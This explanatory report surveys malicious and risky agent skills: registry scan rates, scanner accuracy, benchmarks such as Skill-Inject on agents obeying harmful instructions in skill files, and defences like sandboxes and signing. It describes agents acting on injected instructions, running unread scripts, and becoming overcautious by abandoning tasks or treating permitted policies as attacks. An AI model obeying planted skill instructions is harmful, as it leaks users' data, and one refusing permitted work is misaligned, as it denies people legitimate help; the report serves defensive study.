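In the second test, Saha and colleagues had Hermes Agent choose between two versions of a skill. Both did the same thing, but one had an extra sentence in its description that exaggerated the skill's abilities, urged the agent to use it, or claimed that it was well maintained or trustworthy. In 2,000 trials with each of four models, the agent chose the version with the extra sentence 77.6% of the time on average. Exaggeration and urging had the strongest effect.

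Because the two versions were otherwise equivalent, only the added sentence could have affected the choice. The result doesn't show that an agent would prefer a boastful skill to a better one. But near-identical skills are common on ClawHub, which has more than 2,500 clusters of near-copies (see the first section). An attacker can copy a popular skill, add a flattering sentence and a harmful script, and expect many agents that have both installed to choose the copy.

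### What a listing can tell a user

OpenClaw's *Security Audits* advises users to check a skill's audit status, owner, source, downloads and stars before installing it. Downloads are the weakest of these signals. Before he joined the project, O'Reilly published a test skill with a backdoor and inflated its popularity, and many users then downloaded it. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a vulnerability that let any attacker move a skill to first place on ClawHub. OpenClaw fixed it within 24 hours, according to Rankiteo's *OpenClaw*. Even an accurate download count doesn't show whether users examined a skill or whether it harmed them.

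A name is more trustworthy if the registry checks who may use it, and an account with a long record of honest releases is more trustworthy still, but attackers can take over such accounts. In September 2026 someone published three malicious versions of a memory plugin for OpenClaw on npm, a registry for JavaScript packages. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* reports that they came from an account that had published the project's legitimate versions. A user who checked the plugin's name and owner would have found both correct. But the malicious versions lacked the link to a source-code revision that the project's normal build process records, so checking for that link could have exposed them. Signatures, covered in a later section, can automate such checks.

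A Pass label means the automated checks found nothing serious in the version they examined. Several passes add less assurance than one might expect, because different scanners can miss the same thing. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* describes a campaign of copied skills and plugins for coding agents. Researchers had traced it to 487 public repositories by 26 November. One infected skill was still in a public directory and had a pass from each of three scanning services.

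The clearest warning sign in ClawHavoc was an instruction to install a separate program from outside the registry, which appeared in 338 of the 341 malicious skills in Koi's first audit. A user who ignored every such instruction, or installed the program only from its developer's official site, would have avoided almost all of them. This rule is inconvenient because many legitimate skills also need other software.

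It would not have stopped the remaining three, whose harm was in the code the agent ran. What the agent can reach matters more against those. Walter Haydock, founder of the security firm StackAware, told companies to allow only approved skills, to run OpenClaw on a separate laptop or virtual machine, and to keep confidential data off it until they trust the setup. The fake weather tool could still have stolen the agent's keys from such a machine, but not the passwords and files on the employee's own computer.

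## Registry scans: how many third-party skills are unsafe

Published estimates of the share of third-party skills that are unsafe range from about 0.1% to almost 50%. Most of the spread comes from what each study counts. Some count every skill with a risky pattern, such as a script that reads a stored key, while others count only skills written to harm the user. The studies also cover different registries, and only some checked their scanners' findings by hand.

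### One skill in four has a risky pattern

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one of the first large surveys, *Agent Skills in the Wild*. In December 2025 they collected 42,447 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP, two marketplaces that list skills from public repositories without reviewing them. They kept 31,132 after dropping duplicates, non-English skills, skills with fewer than ten lines of instructions, and 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed. Some of those repositories may have disappeared because they contained malware, so the survey could understate how common unsafe skills are.

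The researchers searched for 14 patterns in four groups: prompt injection, sending data out, gaining more access than the task needs, and risky dependencies or downloads. They found at least one pattern in 8,126 skills, or 26.1% of those scanned.

Each pattern has a fixed severity. High-severity patterns, such as deliberately obscured code, appeared in 5.2% of skills. Another 8.1% had nothing worse than a medium-severity pattern, such as sending data to a fixed outside address. A further 12.8%, almost half of the 26.1% flagged in total, had only low-severity patterns, such as a dependency with no fixed version. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe the high-severity group as "likely malicious", but they found clear signs of malice in only 23 of the 87 highest-risk skills they reviewed by hand, which doesn't support that label. They advise readers to treat the 26.1% as skills that need review.

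The scan had three stages:

1. A static scanner, which reads files without running them, compared each skill with a list of text patterns.
2. LLM Guard, an open-source package of ten specialised scanners, looked for prompt injection, hidden text and exposed passwords. Together, these two stages picked out 12,847 candidates, 90% of which only the static scanner had flagged.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each candidate in full and judged whether the pattern was dangerous in context. It needed a confidence of 0.6 to confirm a finding and 0.8 to overturn one from the static scanner.

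To test the scan, two researchers labelled 200 other skills by hand without seeing its results. They judged 63 of them vulnerable. Of the 60 skills the scan flagged, 52 were vulnerable, a precision of 86.7%. The scan caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills, a recall of 82.5%. The static scanner alone had 71.4% precision and 91.2% recall, so the later stages removed many false alarms but also made the scan miss more vulnerable skills.

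If the 200 skills are representative, these two rates can be used to correct the headline figure:

26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825 ≈ 27.4%.

The correction is small because the false alarms and the misses nearly cancel out. However, precision depends on how common vulnerable skills are, and they were more common in the test sample (31.5%) than in the survey, so Liu, Wang and colleagues used the false-alarm rate instead. The scan wrongly flagged 8 of the 137 sound skills, or 5.8%. With that rate, the corrected estimate is (0.261 − 0.058) / (0.825 − 0.058), or about 26.5%.

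The reported range for the true share of unsafe skills, 23% to 30%, is probably too narrow. The margins of error behind it, about 5 points for both precision and recall, match a calculation based on all 200 skills, but only 60 skills are relevant to precision and 63 to recall. With those counts, the usual 95% intervals are about 76% to 93% for precision and 71% to 90% for recall.

The survey also found vulnerability patterns in 40.6% of skills that included scripts and 24.2% of those that didn't. The paper's abstract describes skills with scripts as "2.12× more likely" to be vulnerable, but 2.12 is the ratio of the odds (skills with a pattern divided by skills without one). The probability was about 1.7 times as high. Some of the difference between the two groups may arise because a script gives the scanner more text to match. Skills without scripts still made up about four-fifths of those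 flagged because they are much more common, so avoiding scripts would leave most of the flagged skills in use.

### From 157 malicious skills to 95

A follow-up, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), looked only for deliberate abuse in 98,380 skills collected from the same two marketplaces in January 2026. Static rules and a language model picked out 4,287 candidates. The researchers ran each one several times in an isolated container with fake keys, recording its network traffic and the files it opened. They saw suspicious behavior in 762. Two of the researchers then reviewed the logs and code and confirmed that 157 skills were malicious.

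The 157 skills make up 0.16% of the collection, or about one in 630. More than half of them came from a single attacker who used a template to imitate well-known brands.

The share of marketplace skills that the earlier survey labeled "likely malicious" was more than thirty times the share confirmed as malicious in the January collection. Growth in the number of listings alone can't explain the gap. Even if none of the newly added skills had a high-severity pattern, the 1,619 skills flagged in December would make up 1.6% of the January collection, ten times the confirmed rate.

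The researchers call 157 a lower bound. They checked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they hadn't confirmed as malicious and classed 1.9% as attacks the test had missed, which suggests about 80 more malicious skills and a total rate of 0.24%. Another 93.2% contained dormant triggers, their term for code that did not activate within the 60-second limit on each run. If all the skills with dormant triggers were malicious, the rate would be about 4%, but a dormant trigger doesn't prove malice.

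The figure may also be too high. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, reviewed the same 157 skills again and confirmed only 95 as malicious, meaning designed to compromise the user. They classed 34 as benign, meaning the skill had an honest purpose and could not cause harm. The other 28 were either risky, with an honest purpose but the potential to cause harm, or suspicious, with unclear intent.

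Liu, Chen and colleagues treated the marketplaces' removal of all 157 skills as independent confirmation. The second review suggests removal is weak evidence. A marketplace also has little to lose by removing a skill it isn't sure about.

*MalSkills* (2026) found a similar rate among about 150,000 skills in seven registries. Its detector flagged 620 skills, and reviewers confirmed 400 of them as malicious, or about 0.27% of the collection. Of those 400, 262 were in three registries that already ran or claimed to run security checks.

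### Snyk's headline and its confirmed count

The security company Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills for its ToxicSkills audit, published on 5 February, and found some kind of security issue in 1,467 of them (36.8%). These issues included reading outside web pages and having access to money, which many legitimate skills need. Prompt injection appeared in 2.6% of the ClawHub skills. People reviewing the flagged skills confirmed that 76 were malicious, or 1.9% of all the skills scanned. The audit's headline, "Prompt Injection in 36%, 1467 Malicious Payloads", uses the figures for all security issues, so it overstates the confirmed malware by a factor of 19.

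The number of skills with at least one issue that Snyk rates critical (prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download) falls between these two counts, at 534 (13.4%). Critical findings are stronger warnings than ordinary ones, but they are still scanner results.

Snyk sells security scanning and ends the post by promoting its products, so it has a commercial reason to publicise a large number. Its researchers' technical account, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, is more careful and leads with the 76 confirmed cases. It reports passwords or keys written into 0.7% of ClawHub skills, whereas the post reports 10.9%. The post also gives 10.9% for suspicious downloads, so its figure for passwords and keys is probably a copying error.

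Snyk also claims that its critical-level detectors have a recall of 90% to 100%, with no false alarms on the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. The recall figure is nearly circular, because the team found its malicious skills by reviewing those the scanner had flagged, so skills the scanner missed could not lower it. The false-alarm result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and popular skills may be easier to classify than others. Snyk's count of 76 malicious skills is also clearly too low, since Koi had already found several hundred on ClawHub (see the previous section).

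### Nearly half of ClawHub gets a warning

Newer scans flag more skills. Yang and colleagues downloaded the security reports that ClawHub shows for about 85,000 skills. SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner, reported at least one high-risk finding for 50.4% of skills and advised against installing 45.8%. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard reported high-risk findings for 28.0% of almost the same skills.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared three other sets of results from ClawHub in June 2026: a language model's, a set of static rules' and VirusTotal's. All three had results for 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these, but all three flagged only 446. Almost every flag meant "suspicious". The language model labelled 22,862 skills "suspicious" and one "malicious".

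Manual review gives a much lower figure, even for unintentional flaws. Li, Guo and colleagues, whose ClawHub study appears in the first section, confirmed that 381 of 48,682 skills (0.8%) had a vulnerable dependency that an agent's input could reach, an exploitable script or a printed secret. Only three of the 381 had more than one of these problems, so a scanner that looks for only one type will miss nearly all the skills with the other types.

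The table groups the counts under three labels. Snyk doesn't use the same labels, so its figures appear under the closest one.

| Label | What counts | Source | Skills | Out of | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable | Any of 14 risky patterns, whatever the author's intent | Liu, Wang and colleagues | 8,126 | 31,132 | 26.1% |
| Vulnerable | Any issue the scanner reports | Snyk | 1,467 | 3,984 | 36.8% |
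| Vulnerable | An unintended flaw confirmed by hand | Li, Guo and colleagues | 381 | 48,682 | 0.8% |
| Suspicious | A critical-level scanner finding | Snyk | 534 | 3,984 | 13.4% |
| Suspicious | A flag from at least one of three scanners | Xiong and Zhang | 24,148 | 61,990 | 39.0% |
| Suspicious | SkillSpector's advice not to install | Yang and colleagues | about 38,700 | 84,560 | 45.8% |
| Malicious | Abuse confirmed by running the skill and reviewing it | Liu, Chen and colleagues | 157 | 98,380 | 0.16% |
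| Malicious | The same skills, after the second review | Yang and colleagues | 95 | 98,380 | 0.10% |
| Malicious | Flagged skills confirmed by hand | *MalSkills* | 400 | about 150,000 | 0.27% |
| Malicious | Flagged skills confirmed by hand | Snyk | 76 | 3,984 | 1.9% |

Snyk probably found the highest rate of malicious skills because it scanned ClawHub during an attack, when the registry was still small. Duplicate skills also affect the counts. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that they came from a few large campaigns. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates, 193 remained.

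### What rules, models and sandboxes detect

Scanners use three methods, and some combine them. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. For scanners that use a language model, the ranges below cover results with Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClawHub's own scanner | Static rules | 7.4% | 0% |
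| skillscan-security | Static rules | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Static rules | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules and a model | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Static rules | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Rules and a model | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Model working as an agent | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |
| skill-vetter | Model working as an agent | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

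**Static rules**, which Hermes's scanner also uses, take almost no compute and give the same result every time. But a rule can match an operation without showing what the operation is for. One rule in Cisco's scanner compares tool names exactly, so it doesn't count `Bash(python3:*)` as permission to use Bash. The expense skill in the first section contains that entry and could set off a false alarm.

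Rules also do badly on harmful instructions written in ordinary language. In one group of test skills with such attacks, Cisco's rules caught 7.5%, while the scanner with Qwen3.6 added caught 96.8%. This weakness matters because Liu, Chen and colleagues found that 84.2% of the harmful elements in their 157 skills were in SKILL.md files.

Rules that are good at finding risky patterns may still be poor at finding malware. *MalSkillBench* tested Skill Security Scan, apparently the scanner that Liu, Wang and colleagues used for their first stage. It found 91.2% of the vulnerable skills in their test but only 8.7% of the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*.

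**Model judges** can compare a skill's actions with its stated purpose, but they still misjudge ordinary behaviour. Across the scanners, 36% of the false-alarm findings that Yang and colleagues examined involved access to keys or local settings. One skill for making phone calls was blocked because it sent its key to the service that issued it, which is how such services normally identify a customer. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library of research skills, lists the same behaviour as a systematic false alarm in scans of its own skills.

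AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a model as the judge, missed malicious skills 412 times across the three models. In 324 of those cases, the model had detected the threat but dismissed it as harmless or outside the scope of the check. A registry could catch some of these skills by sending dismissed findings to a person, though this would require more reviews.

The choice of model also changes the result. With skill-vetter, GPT-5.4 flagged 30.8% of benign skills and Qwen3.6 only 6.3%, though they caught similar shares of the malicious ones. GPT-5.4 also cost more here, about $0.51 per skill compared with about $0.001 for Qwen3.6. Verdicts can also vary between runs of the same model. When Liu, Wang and colleagues ran their classifier three times, it gave the same verdict all three times for 94.5% of candidates.

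**Sandbox runs** execute the skill and record its actions. A fake key planted in the sandbox that turns up in traffic to an unknown server is much stronger evidence than a suspicious line of code. Liu, Wang and colleagues ran sandbox tests on 25 skills that their scanner had flagged with high confidence, and 72% showed exploitable behaviour. But a skill that acts only after a certain date, or only when the agent receives a certain request, may do nothing during the test.

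Authors who know how a scanner works can adapt their skills to get past it, so these detection rates may not last.

### Why most malware alerts are false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malware is rare. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, of which 20 are malicious. A scanner that catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 18 malicious skills and 499 harmless ones.

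| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not malicious | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
| Total | 517 | 9,483 | 10,000 |

Only 18 of the 517 alerts are real, or about 3.5%. In general, if *b* is the share of malicious skills, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, the precision is

*br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Precision measured on a test set can therefore overstate a scanner's precision in a registry, where malicious skills are rarer. In the test by Yang and colleagues, 60% of the skills were malicious, and skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had a precision of 95.7%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision in the registry above would be about 3%.

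Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than raising recall. Catching all 20 malicious skills would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 3.5% to 3.9%, whereas cutting false alarms to 0.5% of harmless skills would raise it to about 27%.

A registry could also act only on skills that two scanners both flag. If the second scanner were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, both would flag about 16 malicious and 25 harmless skills. About 39% of the alerts would then be real, though the registry would miss four malicious skills. Real scanners probably do worse, because many of their false alarms have the same cause, such as ordinary use of a key.

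False-alarm rates may also be higher in a real registry than in a test. SkillSpector flagged at most 22.2% of benign skills in the test but gives warnings against installing 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub. At the test's error rates, about a third of ClawHub's skills would have to be malicious to produce that many warnings, far more than any hand-checked count has found. ClawHub may run the scanner with a different model or settings, but more likely, ordinary skills are flagged more often than the benign ones in the test. Yang and colleagues left risky and suspicious skills, which are the hardest to classify, out of their test.

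### What a clean scan supports

In the example above, a clean scan lowers the chance that a skill is malicious from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 4,700. The size of that reduction depends on the scanner's recall. ClawHub's own rules raised no false alarms in the test but caught only 7.4% of the malicious skills, so a clean result from them would lower the chance only to about 1 in 540. A user who sees a pass label therefore needs to know which scanner produced it and how much malware that scanner catches.

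A clean scan is weaker evidence that a skill has no flaws than that it has no malware, because flaws are much more common. In the 200-skill test by Liu, Wang and colleagues, 11 of the 140 skills that passed (about 8%) were vulnerable. Xiong and Zhang had two people review 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. The reviewers judged that about 24% of the skills that none of the three scanners had flagged contained something a person should check. The sample came from a pool of 276 skills whose files had not changed since March, so the figure may not hold for the whole registry.

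The result also applies only to the files the scanner examined. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills load outside content that can control the agent while it works, as the financial-advice skill in the previous section did.

It is therefore reasonable to consider only skills that pass the scan, but passing doesn't justify giving a skill access to passwords or confidential files. A flagged skill is worth reading before it is rejected, since most warnings turn out to be false. If a malicious skill passes the scan, the harm it does depends partly on whether the agent follows its instructions.

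## Skill-Inject: whether agents follow harmful instructions in a skill file

*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents act on harmful instructions in a SKILL.md file. The researchers added such instructions to 23 skills for work such as editing documents, training models and handling payments. They then gave an agent an ordinary task that called for the skill, such as changing a presentation.

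The benchmark, published in February 2026, has 30 obvious and 41 contextual instructions. An obvious instruction is one that no user could want, such as deleting all the user's files. A contextual instruction, such as sending a copy of every edited file to a server, may be proper or improper depending on the circumstances.

Skill-Inject tested the contextual instructions under three conditions: with the agent's normal settings only, with a company policy added to its standing instructions that permitted the action, and with an added policy that warned that the action broke the rules. When the policy permitted the action, the agent was supposed to carry it out.

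The agents were Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, each running models from its own developer inside an isolated container. After each run, a language model examined the agent's answer, the files and a log of the shell commands, and judged separately whether the agent had completed the user's task and whether it had carried out the added instruction. The task-completion rate excludes cases in which the attack would have destroyed files that the task needed.

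The table shows how often eight of the models carried out the added instruction in a single run.

| Model | Obvious | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, policy forbids | Contextual, policy permits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% |
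| Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% |

The "up to 80%" rate in the paper's abstract seems to count an instruction as successful if any of several attempts worked. The main text gives a range of 41% to 79% for contextual instructions without a policy, but the full results show 8.6% to 67.6%.

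An agent with perfect judgement would score 0% when the policy forbids the action and 100% when it permits it. The eleven models in the contextual test averaged 30% when the policy forbade the action, 48% when it permitted it, and 43% without a policy. Warnings therefore helped, but the policy affected the agents' behaviour much less than it should have.

A low attack rate doesn't always mean good judgement. Opus 4.5 was less likely to carry out actions the policy permitted than actions the policy forbade, and in some runs it described the policy as an attack. Schmotz and colleagues suspect that the model became more suspicious because the policy vouched for the action. Haiku 4.5 carried out few harmful instructions, but without a policy it completed only 65% of the users' tasks, so it may have followed fewer instructions of any kind.

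*SkillHarm* (2026), a benchmark with 879 attacks on 71 skills, found that agents that seemed safe had mostly never opened the tampered file. When agents did open it, they seldom recognised the attack. Success rates reached 86.3% for attacks within one session, and 69.3% for attacks that altered the skill in one session and did the harm in a later one.

Some of the failures that Skill-Inject records when a warning was present are also less clear-cut than the paper suggests. In its backup example, the policy forbids transfers to unapproved destinations but doesn't say whether the server named in the skill is approved. An agent that assumed the server was approved used poor judgement, but it didn't defy an explicit ban.

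Agents also carried out contextual instructions more often when the harmful action was in a script (71.8%) than when SKILL.md stated it directly (53.8%). In many cases, the agent ran the script without reading it.

### Results for newer models

Newer models have since replaced all of those in the table, and their developers report much lower rates for prompt injection in general. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that 2.0% succeeded after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. OpenAI measured rates of 2.9% to 3.8% for indirect attacks on its three GPT-5.6 models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6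 Sol.

These tests hide instructions in material such as web pages and e-mails. A model can learn to ignore any instruction it finds in such material, but it can't do the same with a skill file, which is meant to give it instructions.

In *One Skill, Two Masters*, Hao, Min and colleagues (2026) report testing two attacks on Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5. A script attack modelled on Skill-Inject's took effect within two tries in 44.7% of cases, and an attack of their own design did so in 71.8%. The 44.7% figure implies a single-try rate between 22% and 45%. The comparison with Anthropic's browser test is rough, because the 44.7% comes from only 25 tasks and the browser test used a different model. But the gap is wide enough that a company shouldn't assume resistance to harmful web pages extends to skills.

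In *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with real skills instead of planted instructions. They collected 263 risky skills from two public marketplaces, of which 139 were plainly malicious and 124 were risky only in some contexts. They paired each skill with a harmless task that the agent could complete safely, and told every agent to put the user's goal ahead of the skill's instructions.

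Across 15 combinations of model and host program, agents acted unsafely in 17% to 53% of cases. The average was 22.0% for the malicious skills and 35.6% for the contextual ones. These models also predate the summer of 2026, but the results distinguish two ways an agent can be safe.

| Host program and model | Acted unsafely | Stopped and abandoned the task | Finished the task safely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
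| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 19.4% | 0% | 80.6% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 17.1% | 21.7% | 58.9% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 38.4% | 41.1% |

GPT-5.4 acted unsafely almost as rarely as Sonnet 4.6 but finished about twice as many tasks safely. Stopping is sometimes right, because the agent may need to ask the user a question. Still, a company that compared only rates of unsafe behaviour would miss most of the difference between these agents.

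Gemini 3.1 Pro warned about the risk in 72.6% of cases, but in 8.0% of all cases it either took the unsafe action despite recognising the risk or warned the user only afterwards.

### The same instruction for two users

Suppose a company gives all its employees the same presentation skill, which tells the agent to copy each edited file to a backup server. A marketing employee asks the agent to update a product presentation. Copying the file is appropriate because company policy requires a backup of all marketing material.

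An employee in human resources then uses the skill to update slides that list individual salaries. Company policy forbids storing salary data outside the HR system, so this time the copy is improper. The skill, its author, the instruction and the server are the same as before. Only the file's contents and the rule that applies to them are different, and neither is in the skill.

Many defences against prompt injection rely on telling instructions apart from data, or on ranking instructions by source. Neither approach gives the right result in both of these cases. If the agent ignores instructions in skills, it won't make the marketing backup, and most of the reason for having skills is lost. If it obeys every skill from a trusted author, it leaks the salaries. A scan before installation can't tell the two cases apart either, because it has no information about which files the agent will later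 edit.

Skills written by honest authors can also make agents less safe. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested five models on three benchmarks with skills that contained nothing harmful. When users made harmful requests, every model took more unsafe actions with the skills than without them. The skills made the agents more capable of carrying out both harmless and harmful requests. With mixed collections of skills, accuracy on harmless requests rose by an average of 11.4 percentage points, and unsafe actions on harmful requests rose by 13.0.

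Schmotz and colleagues therefore recommend treating skills as untrusted by default, giving each one only the access it needs, and checking, in context, any action with effects outside the agent. Companies can apply several such controls while the agent runs.

### What allowed-tools allows

The `allowed-tools` field in a skill's header is a request for advance approval of the tools it lists, so leaving a tool off the list doesn't forbid it. Li, Wu and colleagues point out that the specification sets no rule for enforcing the field, which is why Claude Code and Anthropic's Agent SDK can treat it differently.

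The field can leave the user with less protection in a product that applies it. The expense skill in the first section lists `Bash(python3:*)`, which covers any command that starts with `python3`. The agent could run the script without asking the user for permission, even the imagined version that copies the employee's files to another computer. If the skill came from a stranger, that person would have written both the script and the permission to run it.

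A reviewer should therefore treat the field in an imported skill as a request to skip a check, and delete any entry the task doesn't need. An administrator can test how a product handles the field by installing a harmless skill that lists only file reading there, then asking the agent to run a simple command with that skill. If the command runs, the product doesn't enforce the field as a restriction. Real limits have to come from the product's permission settings or a sandbox.

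### The consent gap

A user's one-time approval of a skill also covers later actions that the user hasn't seen. Li, Wu and colleagues call this a consent gap.

ChatGPT Plugins had a smaller gap between what users approved and what the tool could do. Users enabled a plugin for one conversation at a time, and it could make only the types of call declared in its manifest, the file that described its functions. Programs that connect agents to MCP servers can ask the user to confirm each action. A skill has no binding list of actions, and it stays approved after the user enables it.

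Part of the gap arises when the files change after approval. A product can close that part by tying the approval to a content hash and requesting approval again whenever the hash changes. The rest remains even if the files stay the same. Suppose an employee approves the expense skill in January to add up travel costs, and in March the agent loads it for a spreadsheet that also contains colleagues' bank details. The employee has never decided whether the skill's script should read those details, and the product doesn't request approval again because the hash is unchanged.

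### Asking before each outside effect

A product can narrow the gap by asking the user just before the agent acts, but only if the question has enough detail for the user to judge the action. The HR employee would learn almost nothing from "Run backup.py?", whereas "Copy salaries.pptx to the central backup server?" names the file and its destination.

When an agent asks for approval often, users who have approved many harmless requests stop reading them, which is usually called approval fatigue. If an agent asked 50 times a day and one request in 5,000 were harmful, the user would see a harmful request about once every hundred working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Skill-Inject and OpenSkillRisk ran their agents in containers with no person approving each action, so neither measures how many harmful requests a user with approval fatigue would approve.

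The best remedy is probably for agents to ask for permission less often. An agent can read files and draft text in its working folder without asking, and ask only before it sends data out, spends money, or deletes something it can't restore. The expense report would then need no permission prompts, so any that appeared would stand out.

### Checking actions against the request

Software can make some of these decisions for the user. *APEX* (2026) describes a system that works out what a request authorises before the agent reads any untrusted material. It has four main steps:

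1. A model turns the user's request into a fixed contract, which lists the permitted outside effects and where the details of each may come from. For an e-mail, the contract might permit one message to an address in the user's contact list.
2. When the agent proposes an outside effect, APEX checks whether the contract and the records of earlier tool calls justify the action and every detail of it.
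3. APEX also plants unique markers in untrusted material, in places that the task has no reason to use. If a marker turns up in a proposed action, the agent has drawn on something it shouldn't have.
4. If APEX rejects the action, it repairs the proposal, hands the remaining work to a fresh agent, or stops.

APEX cut successful attacks on Skill-Inject cases from 28.9% to 0.56% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash was both agent and checker. These percentages match 52 and 1 of 180 cases. Task completion fell from 83.3% to 78.9% under attack and from 82.2% to 81.1% on clean tasks.

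The paper also reports no successes for attacks designed to get past defences. For skills, its percentages fit a sample of 44 cases, and zero successes in 44 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. An older defence called TaskShield also stopped all the original attacks in that sample, but task completion was 40.9%, compared with 75.0% without a defence and 84.1% with APEX.

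APEX is difficult to apply to skills mainly because people use skills to avoid spelling out every step. A marketing employee who asks for an updated presentation doesn't mention a backup. A contract based only on that request would probably block the proper copy as well as the improper one, unless the company's backup rule were part of the trusted input. The developers acknowledge that vague requests can produce contracts that block legitimate work. They also exclude effects that bypass the interfaces APEX monitors, so a script that opened its own network connection could escape the check.

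Liu, Hui and colleagues tried a simpler defence, a guard skill that tells the agent how to recognise risky skills. When they let the agent decide whether to load the guard, unsafe behaviour fell by only 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. When they loaded the guard in advance, unsafe behaviour fell by 11 to 21 points, but the agents also became needlessly defensive with 22.5% of harmless skills. The researchers wrote the guard around the benchmark's own risk categories, so it would probably help less against other risks.

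That rate of false alarms matters because malicious skills are rare. In the previous section's example of 10,000 skills, 20 of them malicious, using each skill once with the guard loaded would prevent about 3 harmful runs and interfere with about 2,200 harmless ones. The guard would prevent more harm if many of the other skills carried contextual risks, but few users would tolerate so many interruptions.

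### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what an action can reach, even if neither the model nor the user recognises the danger. The expense skill only needs to read one spreadsheet and write one summary, without using the network. In a sandbox with only that access, the file-copying script couldn't read any other files or send data over the network.

Setting these limits takes work because the format doesn't require a skill to declare what access it needs. Li, Wu and colleagues argue that, as a result, neither a user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a sandbox is adequate. A practical approach is to start with almost no access and add permissions when legitimate tasks fail. Some runs will fail at first, and an administrator in a hurry may grant too much access.

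Sandboxes also help with some of the risks that models are worst at judging. In OpenSkillRisk, agents acted unsafely in about half of the cases in which a skill tried to take control of the agent or expand its authority, compared with 19% when it tried to send data out. A sandbox can make the agent's settings and skill files read-only, which would stop many attempts to take control or expand authority, as well as attacks that alter a skill in one session and do the harm in another. But the agent then couldn't improve its own skills, so Hermes's background review would no longer work. A company that wants both the protection and the improvements could let the agent write proposed changes to a separate folder for a person to review.

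Network access is harder to limit when a task needs some of it. A sandbox that lets the agent upload marketing slides to the backup server also lets it upload salary slides. The company could run HR work in a separate sandbox without access to that server, which would enforce the rule without relying on the model to apply it. Even then, a sandbox can't prevent harm from actions it permits. A bad skill can miscalculate the totals or delete the spreadsheet it is allowed to edit, so the company needs independent checks and backups that the agent can't reach.

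### Short-lived credentials

Attackers can keep using stolen passwords and keys long after a session ends. Li, Wu and colleagues cite a campaign in July 2026 that reached more than 1.7 million installations and collected login keys and cloud credentials from developers' computers and automated build systems.

A company can make such thefts less useful to an attacker by giving the agent temporary credentials instead of the employee's permanent ones. For the expense report, the agent might receive a token that gives read access to one folder and expires after 15 minutes. An attacker who obtained it would have little time to use it and couldn't open the employee's e-mail with it.

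Short-lived tokens can expire and interrupt long tasks, and a scheduled job needs a way to get a new token when nobody is present. If the agent can request new tokens freely, a harmful skill may be able to do the same. The service that issues tokens should therefore run outside the sandbox and enforce its own limits on each job's access.

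## NVIDIA's signed skills: proving where a skill came from and which version runs

A sandbox and short-lived credentials limit the harm a skill can do, but they don't show whether the agent is running the files that somebody reviewed. A digital signature can help show that. NVIDIA signs the skills it publishes for its own software. These skills cover work such as planning delivery routes and training models, and in June 2026 NVIDIA's public catalogue held 110 of them, for 24 products. In its announcement, NVIDIA describes the signing as a public experiment.

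### How a signature covers a folder

A publisher signs files with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate ties the public key to the publisher's name. NVIDIA uses a format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which NVIDIA had already used for AI models. As NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains, the signature covers the whole folder, including scripts and reference files. For the expense skill in the first section, the process would work like this:

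1. The publisher computes a content hash of each file and lists the hashes beside the file names.
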